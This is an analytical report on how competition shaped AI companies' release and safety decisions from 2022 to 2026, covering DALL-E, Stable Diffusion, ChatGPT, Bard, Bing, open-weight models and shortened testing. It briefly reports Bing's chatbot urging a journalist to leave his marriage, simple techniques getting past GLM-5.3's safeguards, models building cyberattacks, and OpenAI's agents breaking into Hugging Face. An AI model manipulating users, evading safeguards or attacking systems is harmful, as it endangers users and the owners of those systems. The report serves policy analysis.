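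OpenAI credited better safety systems for both September changes and did not name a competitor as a reason for either. Its email to users, quoted by Gizmodo, said that "with improvements to our safety system, DALL-E is now ready" for edited faces. The email also cited requests from filmmakers, people who wanted to try out hairstyles, and a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL-E to show patients possible results. When OpenAI ended the waiting list nine days later, it said that "learning from real-world use has allowed us to improve our safety systems". Journalists made the connection to competition. Verdict noted that the new rule on faces came as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were offering users fewer restrictions, and The Washington Post wrote that upstarts had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example.

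The waiting list would almost certainly have ended anyway, since OpenAI had said in May that it wanted to admit people faster, and by July it had opened the trial to about a million people. Competition could have changed the date by a few weeks or months. OpenAI's decision to drop its ban on uploading realistic faces is better evidence of outside pressure. It had listed the ban in July among the precautions it took before opening the trial, and dropped it two months later. Its filters may have improved in the meantime, but they still had obvious gaps. The Post's reporter uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although the rules prohibited images of public figures.

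Users may also have mattered more than rivals. Abran Maldonado, a community liaison for OpenAI, thought the company was finally listening to people who had resented its rules all along. The two explanations overlap, because users have more influence when they can go elsewhere. Without internal documents from that summer, the evidence shows at most that Stable Diffusion probably hastened the change to OpenAI's rules on faces.

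Google was still withholding Imagen at the end of September, five months after DALL-E 2's preview and a month after anyone could download Stable Diffusion. If those releases set a new minimum for access, Google had not yet met it. But no one restored the earlier restrictions. Stability AI could not recall its weights, and companies relaxed their image rules further in 2024 and 2025. Developers continued to withhold some other models from the public, including Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

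### The backlash against Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI soon tried to tighten its rules. On 24 November 2022 it announced Stable Diffusion 2.0, which made better images but was worse at producing sexual content and imitating particular artists. The Verge (2022) reported that users were angry that the update "nerfs", or weakens, those abilities. Meyer (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that the first version was barely three months old.

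Users could switch off the first version's filter. For version 2.0, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data, leaving the model far fewer to learn from. Two weeks later it partly reversed the change with version 2.1, which was trained with a less aggressive filter but still excluded adult content. The company said it had listened to users, and that version 2.0's filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them.

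After three months, some users apparently felt entitled to have an ability kept in the next version. The complaints do not show how many people felt this way, and some users may just have wanted better pictures of people. But Stability AI had not taken anything away, since users could keep using the first version. Even if it had ignored every complaint, its stricter rules would have applied only to people who chose to upgrade.

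## ChatGPT's launch and the response of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google, Meta and Anthropic already had chatbots, but Google had limited access to its chatbot and Anthropic had kept its own private. Within four months, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were offering chatbots to outside users. Reporters saw internal documents in which Google treated ChatGPT as a threat, so the evidence that the launch influenced rivals is much stronger than it is for Stable Diffusion. But OpenAI had itself hurried because it feared that a competitor would go first, and it had already been planning to launch chatbots in early 2023. The launch probably brought its rivals' releases forward by months rather than years.

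### What the other companies had already built

Two Google researchers had built a chatbot by early 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Executives feared that releasing it could damage Google's reputation and search advertising. Google announced LaMDA that year, and in August 2022 it let the public try a limited version through its AI Test Kitchen app.

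Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said in an interview that Google would not yet let people mass-produce AI content without controls, and that it would be irresponsible "for us to be the people driving that" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*). His remarks are useful evidence because he made them before ChatGPT's success gave him a reason to defend Google's caution.

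Google's caution also suited its business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Google could also be liable if a chatbot's single answer was harmful or plagiarised. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told The Washington Post that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

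Meta had been less consistent. It left BlenderBot online after the chatbot made racist comments in August 2022, but withdrew Galactica, its science tool, that November after critics complained of inaccurate and biased summaries. Before publishing research or launching a product, Meta's employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicity, including how people might misinterpret the work. Public relations staff also reviewed some projects, so Meta was partly trying to avoid embarrassment.

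Anthropic, a start-up of about 50 people, had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it. He told Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, that it had given safety research priority over public deployment. Both explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, when a missed opportunity could also be presented as a sacrifice. But the decision did set Anthropic back considerably, and Amodei has since said that it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

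### Why OpenAI launched in November

OpenAI had spent 2022 working towards GPT-4, a much stronger language model, and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November its executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an older model. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by launching chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and hoped that early users' feedback would help improve GPT-4, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times column. ChatGPT went online 13 days after staff were told to release a chatbot.

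A Reuters investigation from June 2026 identified the rival as Anthropic. OpenAI had been considering a March launch for its assistant, but in mid-November Altman heard rumours about Anthropic's project and ordered a chatbot as quickly as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long-running feud shaping the future of AI*. Other accounts give less weight to competition. According to a Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised tools, then returned to it after those failed to catch on with its own staff. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled an entire executive meeting on whether to release ChatGPT at all, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. These accounts are compatible, since the failure of the specialised tools would explain why OpenAI chose a chatbot,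 and the rumours would explain why it allowed only two weeks.

If Reuters is right, Anthropic's attempt to avoid a race helped start one. In the game Askell and colleagues described, a company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. OpenAI knew or suspected that Claude existed, but Anthropic had made no public promise to keep withholding it. The possibility that a rival will release a model any day can put nearly as much pressure on a company as an actual release.

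OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT to change the industry. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched, according to an account quoted by Willison. Others bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI was more deliberate in giving ChatGPT greater freedom to comment on sensitive subjects. Altman and some other executives had found DALL-E 2's safeguards heavy-handed.

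### Google's reviews, December 2022 to February 2023

At the December staff meeting, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google. Jeff Dean, who led its AI division, cited "reputational risk" and said the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

Grant and Metz based their report of Google's "code red" on a memo and an audio recording, which showed that Pichai had already upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. They included staff who normally looked for harm in products.

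In January The New York Times described an internal Google presentation on product reviews. Google would speed up approvals through the "Green Lane", find ways for teams to review their own AI products and "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, according to the reprint in Khaleej Times. Deccan Herald's reprint, *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin for AI fight*, adds that for some products Google would try to curb hate speech, dangerous content and misinformation instead of preventing them, for example by blocking certain words. A faster review can be just as strict if the company hires more reviewers, but letting developers review their own work is harder to defend, and accepting more risk lowers the standard by definition. Altman complained on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew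 more powerful.

By the end of January Google had told one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", in a memo that CNBC obtained. On 6 February, the day before Microsoft was due to present a new version of its search engine, Bing, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that "trusted testers" would use it first and that the public would get it "in the coming weeks". In Google's publicity, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After journalists pointed out the error, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

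### The dispute over Bard's risk assessment

Google's employees tested Bard in February, and many warned that it was not ready. One called it a liar, and another thought its advice on landing a plane and scuba diving could injure anyone who followed it. In March, Google overruled an internal risk assessment and opened Bard to the public, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* (Rowe, 2023).

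An anonymous former employee later gave more detail in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. According to the former employee, the reviewers judged Bard unsafe, and Jen Gennai, then Google's director of responsible innovation, edited their responses before sending the product to senior management. The former employee also said that managers refused staff requests to examine Bard's training data because Google was losing to ChatGPT.

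Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not typically go through those steps. Google said the claims were old, came from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launched AI products. In January, it had said that it tested its technology internally for safety and considered the broader effects on society. Without seeing the assessment, nobody outside Google can tell how serious the reviewers' objections were or whether the company fixed any of the problems before the launch.

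Gennai's defence still implies that a company can offer a product to the public with less review than usual if it calls the product a preview. Google called Bard an experiment, and OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview. Such a label may make users more careful, but it does not reduce the number of people exposed to mistakes.

The old reviews may not have been very demanding either. The same former employee said that many reviewers had no technical background and that product teams could refuse to run the tests reviewers asked for. Gebru said of her own team, "if we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting". If both accounts are right, Google gave up less protection in 2023 than the word "overruled" suggests.

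### Microsoft and the limits on Bing

Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and had just agreed a further deal worth $10 billion. It presented Bing's chatbot on 7 February, at first giving access only to a limited group. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Executives rarely admit so openly that they want a launch to make a rival react. The boast does not prove that Bing had this effect, because Google had announced Bard the day before.

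According to Fast Company Middle East, early users had mixed opinions of the new Bing. In one long conversation, the chatbot urged a New York Times journalist to end his marriage and be with it. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 questions per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. It began raising the limits within days and continued to do so over the following months.

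In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in less than a day after it posted racist messages. The comparison with Bing is imperfect, because Tay's posts were much worse than Bing's declarations of love. But by 2023 Microsoft was trying to win users from Google, which gave it a reason to keep a misbehaving chatbot running. The limits on Bing were a real safeguard, and they show that a company could tighten its rules during a race. But no rival had to copy these limits, which made Bing less useful than ChatGPT for long conversations.

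### What users came to expect

ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, according to Khaleej Times, while Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach 10 million. ChatGPT was getting about 5 million visits a day, or about one for every six users, so many of them had probably tried it out of curiosity and did not yet depend on it. By its third anniversary, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, and chatbots had become the main way people used language models, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

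Users accepted ChatGPT even though it often invented facts. Altman told them that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Meta had withdrawn Galactica less than two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, partly because of the same flaw. Galactica was meant to summarise science, so it needed to be accurate, but people could enjoy ChatGPT's poems and essays without believing them. OpenAI also benefited from being new. A Google employee told The Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies.

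People did not extend this tolerance equally to every company or every use. New York City's schools banned ChatGPT, mainly to stop pupils from handing in its work as their own. Investors punished Google for one wrong answer about a telescope while millions of people were getting wrong answers from ChatGPT every day. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT was too inaccurate and too expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business. ChatGPT raised the minimum that people expected a chatbot to do, but it is less clear that it lowered the accuracy they expected from a search engine. Google and Microsoft took the risk of being judged by that standard when they connected chatbots to search.

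### How far the launch moved rivals forward

The best evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's behaviour comes from the company's own documents. Google reorganised teams because of ChatGPT in December, and in January it planned to accept more risk and told engineers to work on a response. Ghahramani had ruled out an uncontrolled release only weeks earlier. ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", according to a *Nature* article republished by the AI Now Institute as *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*.

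But the other companies were already moving in the same direction, and the launch did not affect them all equally:

| Company | Position before ChatGPT | What followed | Likely effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Limited access to LaMDA; full release planned for late 2022, according to a former engineer | Bard opens to the public in March 2023 | Faster launch and looser reviews |
| Microsoft | Investor in OpenAI since 2019 | Bing's chatbot in February 2023 | More urgency, but it would have used OpenAI's models anyway |
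| Anthropic | Claude finished but withheld | Claude launches in March 2023 | Removed its main reason for waiting |
| Meta | BlenderBot public, Galactica withdrawn | Staff ask for faster approvals; no comparable assistant until September 2023 | Pressure inside the company, but no quick launch |

Blake Lemoine, the former engineer who described Google's plan for LaMDA, had left the company by the time of the planned release. Pichai and Dean did not mention the plan in December when employees asked about a missed opportunity, which is odd if it was still in force. Google probably had no firm release date.

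OpenAI's plans allow a rough estimate of the effect. If it had waited for GPT-4, its chatbot would have arrived in March 2023, about three and a half months later than it did. Google opened Bard a little under four months after ChatGPT's launch. If it had reacted to a March launch at the same speed, Bard would have opened in July. On these assumptions, OpenAI's decision in November not to wait brought Bard's launch forward by three or four months.

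The true figure could be smaller, because another start-up might have released a popular chatbot that winter. It could also be larger, because OpenAI had already shelved its chatbot once and might have done so again without the rumours about Claude. Amodei gave a similar estimate for his own decision. On a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said that Anthropic had probably gained the world "a few months" by holding Claude back in 2022. He has an interest in believing that the delay achieved something, but his estimate is hardly exaggerated, since ChatGPT launched only a few months after the summer of 2022.

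Anthropic's own launch is the clearest case of a company dropping its restraint because a rival had acted. Amodei said on the podcast that once someone else had started the arms race, "now we can release our model". In *Core views on AI safety*, the company gave a different explanation, writing that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk Claude would add to that of competitors' products. But Anthropic did not simply rush Claude out. By March, a few partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had been testing it for months, according to Singh in *Anthropic*.

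The change in Google's reviews may matter more than a few months' difference in launch dates, because a lower standard of review can apply to every later product, while launch dates stop mattering once every company has launched. If ChatGPT had come out with GPT-4, Google might have lowered its standard in mid-2023 instead, so the November 2022 launch may have affected only the timing.

### Whether the caution of 2022 returned

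Google has shown no public sign of returning to its earlier reviews. It disbanded Gennai's team and moved its work to the departments for compliance and for trust and safety. The former employee told Fox News Digital that risk assessments then shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might affect the business. In February 2024, Google responded to public ridicule by switching off a feature of its chatbot, by then called Gemini, that had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. It promised "extensive testing" before restoring the feature and kept the rest of the chatbot online.

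The alarm that had justified the Green Lane eventually faded. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If Google had shortened its reviews only because it was behind, this would have been the time to lengthen them again. It apparently did not, which is weak evidence of a ratchet. The evidence is weak because companies seldom publish their internal review procedures, and because Google was still in a close race even if it was no longer losing.

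Companies have since become more cautious about other dangers. Several now test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or making weapons, risks that hardly came up in the arguments over Bard. Anthropic is also holding back models again. On 30 November 2026, exactly four years after ChatGPT's launch, it announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause delays its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Its existing chatbot, far more capable than the one Amodei withheld in 2022, remains available to the public.

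## Open-weight releases, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. By the end of 2026 anyone could download Chinese models that trailed the best closed ones by a few months, while Meta had launched a closed model. The clearest case of an open release changing a rival's policy was DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Ten weeks later OpenAI announced its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, but companies could still stop publishing new ones.

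### LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral

Meta had released OPT-175B for non-commercial use in 2022, and it licensed LLaMA on similar terms. But LLaMA was unusually good for its size. Meta reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. The company approved applicants for access one by one. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, and the approval process then did little to limit who could get them.

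When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it dropped case-by-case vetting and allowed commercial use as well as research. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that openness lets more developers build on a model and more people find its faults. The licence still excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) says this clause was meant to limit companies like OpenAI.

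Before Meta changed its terms, Falcon-40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and MPT-30B, from the American start-up MosaicML, had come out in May and June with no restrictions on use, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks model releases. Meta may have been responding to the leak or keeping up with these models, or it may have intended a commercial version all along.

In September 2023 the French start-up Mistral released Mistral 7B, also without restrictions. It had about a tenth of the parameters of the largest Llama 2 but scored nearly as well, 111 against 113, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Some other developers then loosened their licences. Alibaba restricted its first Qwen models in September 2023 but released several of their successors without restrictions in February 2024. DeepSeek dropped its restrictions between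 its V3 model of December 2024 and the May 2025 version of R1. Meta, which had done the most to make open weights popular, was still restricting Llama 4 in April 2025. The dates alone do not show that Mistral's release caused other developers to loosen their licences.

### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's responses

Unlike OpenAI's reasoning model o1, R1 was free for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most popular free one in Apple's App Store. OpenAI responded several times over the next six and a half months:

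| Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7 | Altman promises to bring some releases forward |
| 31 January | 11 | Releases o3-mini, including to free users |
| 31 January | 11 | Altman says OpenAI needs a different open-source strategy |
| By 7 February | 18 | Shows fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning |
| 31 March | 70 | Announces an open-weight model |
| 5 August | 197 | Releases the model, gpt-oss |

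Sam Altman gave the most explicit response to R1 on 27 January 2025. In a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, he praised what R1 could do for its price, called it invigorating to have a new competitor and said, "we will pull up some releases". He did not say which ones. The obvious candidate is o3-mini, but OpenAI had previewed it in December, as Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) noted. Altman had also posted on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it did. R1 can therefore have moved the launch by a few days at most. It more likely affected the price, since o3-mini was the first reasoning model offered to free ChatGPT users, and R1 was already free to use.

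The fuller reasoning summaries are better evidence of imitation, although OpenAI attributed them to requests from users. Days earlier, TechRadar's reviewer had complained that o3-mini showed little of its reasoning compared with R1. OpenAI added a step in which the model reviewed its own reasoning, removed anything unsafe and simplified the rest. Some users were annoyed that they were still getting a summary.

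According to Willison (2025), Altman made his remark about strategy in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, when asked about releasing model weights. He said that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority. In the same session, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), someone asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He said that OpenAI would produce better models but keep less of a lead than in previous years.

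Two months later it had become enough of a priority to announce. One reason OpenAI had given for staying closed was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. R1 weakened that argument, because a Chinese company now had a comparable model and was giving it away. (There were signs that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on o1's outputs, so keeping the weights secret had not fully protected OpenAI either.)

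People in the industry told Goldman that DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. Banks may not want customers' data to leave their own computers, and manufacturers may want AI in machines with no internet connection, so OpenAI was missing customers that a closed model couldn't serve. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, did not see the decision as a big reaction to DeepSeek and thought OpenAI also wanted to take influence from Meta. Altman seemed to have Meta in mind when he promised not to do anything "silly" like excluding services with more than 700 million users.

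But OpenAI had these commercial reasons for years before January 2025 and did not act on them. R1 probably settled an argument inside the company, though it is hard to be more confident without internal documents like those from Google after ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI released

The larger version of gpt-oss has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip. OpenAI released it under a licence with few restrictions. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to widen access, particularly for smaller organisations and emerging markets, and to spread models made in the United States. The model also shows its full chain of thought, which OpenAI still hid in ChatGPT. The company hoped researchers would use it to study how to monitor reasoning, but told developers not to show the raw text directly to users because it might contain harmful content.

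Rao had predicted that the model would be big but not too big, since a bigger one would compete with OpenAI's own paid products. He was right. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, against 141 for gpt-oss. Alibaba's best open model at the time scored 146. OpenAI had accepted that a leading company should publish some weights, but it still kept its best ones closed.

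### The Chinese models of 2026

R1 mattered more as a shock to the industry than as a competitor. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot, can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic makes its money from. Open models can also be much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long simulated attack on a computer network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

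The Chinese companies released these models in quick succession. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 came out four days apart in April. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days later, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Models of this size take months to train, so one launch can hardly have caused another that followed within days, though it could have changed the date.

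American companies kept the safeguards on their closed models, and Anthropic responded with a warning. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those on the Claude models tested. GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making a free one look dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

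### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag of open models behind closed ones matters because it is roughly how long a company can keep a dangerous ability to itself by restricting a model. Epoch AI takes the best open model on a given day and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. AISI compares models on cybersecurity alone, using short tasks and simulated networks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved.

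| Ability and source | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

There is no clear trend in these figures, and changing the definition can alter them as much as a year of progress can. Epoch AI's figure of four months rises to six if the open model has to outscore the closed one rather than come close to it. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the time, while Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

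The true lag is probably longer than most of these estimates. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot have practised on. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones, with the smallest gap around the release of R1. Closed companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison. However, AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

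Even a short delay can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview during its restricted release found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They say GLM-5.3 ended that head start. Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate is a little more reassuring. It puts open models six or seven months behind closed ones. GLM-5.3 was released no later than August, so by that estimate it is level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

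### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. They are easier to follow with an example, here an attack using GLM-5.3:

1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal attacks people through Firefox, the web browser, after its developers have published a security fix but before users receive the update.
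2. **Work out the existing risk without open models.** Skilled attackers can already study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, and others can try to trick a closed model into doing so.
3. **Work out the existing defences.** Browsers update themselves, and security teams watch for attacks.
4. **Find evidence of the marginal risk.** Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.
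5. **Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk.** Developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, though this is harder for software that updates slowly.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, it is unclear how many criminals lacked the skill to do this but would pay $1,000 for it.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that the research was not good enough to judge others, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They thought people often disagreed about open models because each study covered only some of the steps in assessing risk. The evidence on marginal risk, the fourth step, is now much better for cyberattacks and less favourable to open release than it was.

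### How each release raises the baseline

OpenAI used this kind of argument to justify releasing gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that the company gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to intervene afterwards. They trained a version of gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology, and compared it with three Chinese open models. On most tests, at least one of these came close to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

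But two of the three Chinese models, Kimi K2 and a new version of Qwen 3, had been out for less than four weeks. If OpenAI had been ready in June, it would have had to use a lower baseline. And gpt-oss raised the baseline a little further. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the specially trained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss and again find that it adds almost nothing. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness, though OpenAI compared each of those versions with its own previous one.

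This objection applies more to how companies use the argument than to the original version. The second step is to assess the risk without any open models, so a new open release should not change the answer. OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with other open models. But even the original baseline rises over time, because it includes closed models, which keep improving.

Withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. But every developer can make this argument, and the small increases in danger compound. A fixed limit would stop this process, and OpenAI also applied one by checking that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" capability threshold in its safety framework. Wallace and colleagues were also cautious in not giving the Chinese models the same training, so those models may already have been more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

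### The case for open weights

Defenders of open models think critics count the risks more carefully than the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues list among the benefits innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of the power to decide what models may do. A hospital or a government can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, and AISI depends on this for some of its safety research.

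Open models are also useful for defence. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage AI risks, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

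Papadatos has the stronger argument for the most dangerous abilities, since a restricted release can give defenders a strong model months before attackers have one. But Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview, and a small company left off the list might have had no better tool than an open model. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of dependence on a few firms.

### Whether companies could stop publishing weights

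Meta has partly stopped releasing the weights of its models. In April 2026, a year after publishing the weights of Llama 4, it launched Muse Spark, which customers can use only through Meta's servers. Zuckerberg had signaled the change in a public letter in July 2025, writing that more capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

As one would expect of a ratchet, other developers kept releasing open weights after Meta withheld those of Muse Spark. Kimi K2.6 appeared 12 days after Muse Spark and DeepSeek V4 four days after that, both with open weights. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark scored 155 and Kimi K2.6 scored 152, so the best open model would have scored only about three points higher if Meta had released Muse Spark's weights.

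Some companies that publish open weights have also, more quietly, kept other models closed. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model, on its own servers in 2025 and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in 2026, while continuing to publish other models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5. These companies usually seem to publish good models while selling access to better ones, for reasons that may have little to do with safety.

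Governments could also intervene. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If that licensing covers the weights of new models, Beijing could delay or refuse a particular release, but the draft does not look like an attempt to end open publication. Washington has its own reasons to hesitate before intervening. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

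If every developer stopped releasing open weights, the old copies would matter less each month. The best closed models gained roughly one point a month on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, the average gap between open and closed models, which was 8 points in early 2026, would grow to about 20 within a year of the last open release. But the existing copies would remain as capable as they are now. GLM-5.3, for example, could still attack any computer whose owner had not fixed the flaws it can exploit.

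## Shorter testing and later safety reports, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 it gave some testers less than a week with o3, a far more capable model. People involved told the Financial Times that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with its rivals. Competition probably was the cause, but there is little evidence that those rivals shortened their own testing. Several companies also published safety reports late or not at all in 2024 and 2025, though this did not become normal practice.

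### From a finished model to a launch

Before releasing o3, OpenAI's staff tested whether the model would refuse harmful requests, whether users could trick it into complying, and whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. To measure dangerous abilities, testers try different instructions, tools and amounts of computing time to find the most a model can do. This is called *elicitation*, and doing it badly can make a dangerous model look harmless.

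According to the o3 system card, which OpenAI (2025) published on launch day, 16 April, the company also gave early and near-final versions of the model to outside groups. METR, a research non-profit, studied how well o3 could work on its own, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs tested it on cyberattacks. The UK's AISI tested an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the company's results and put o3 below the "High" capability threshold for every danger OpenAI tracks. The group only makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

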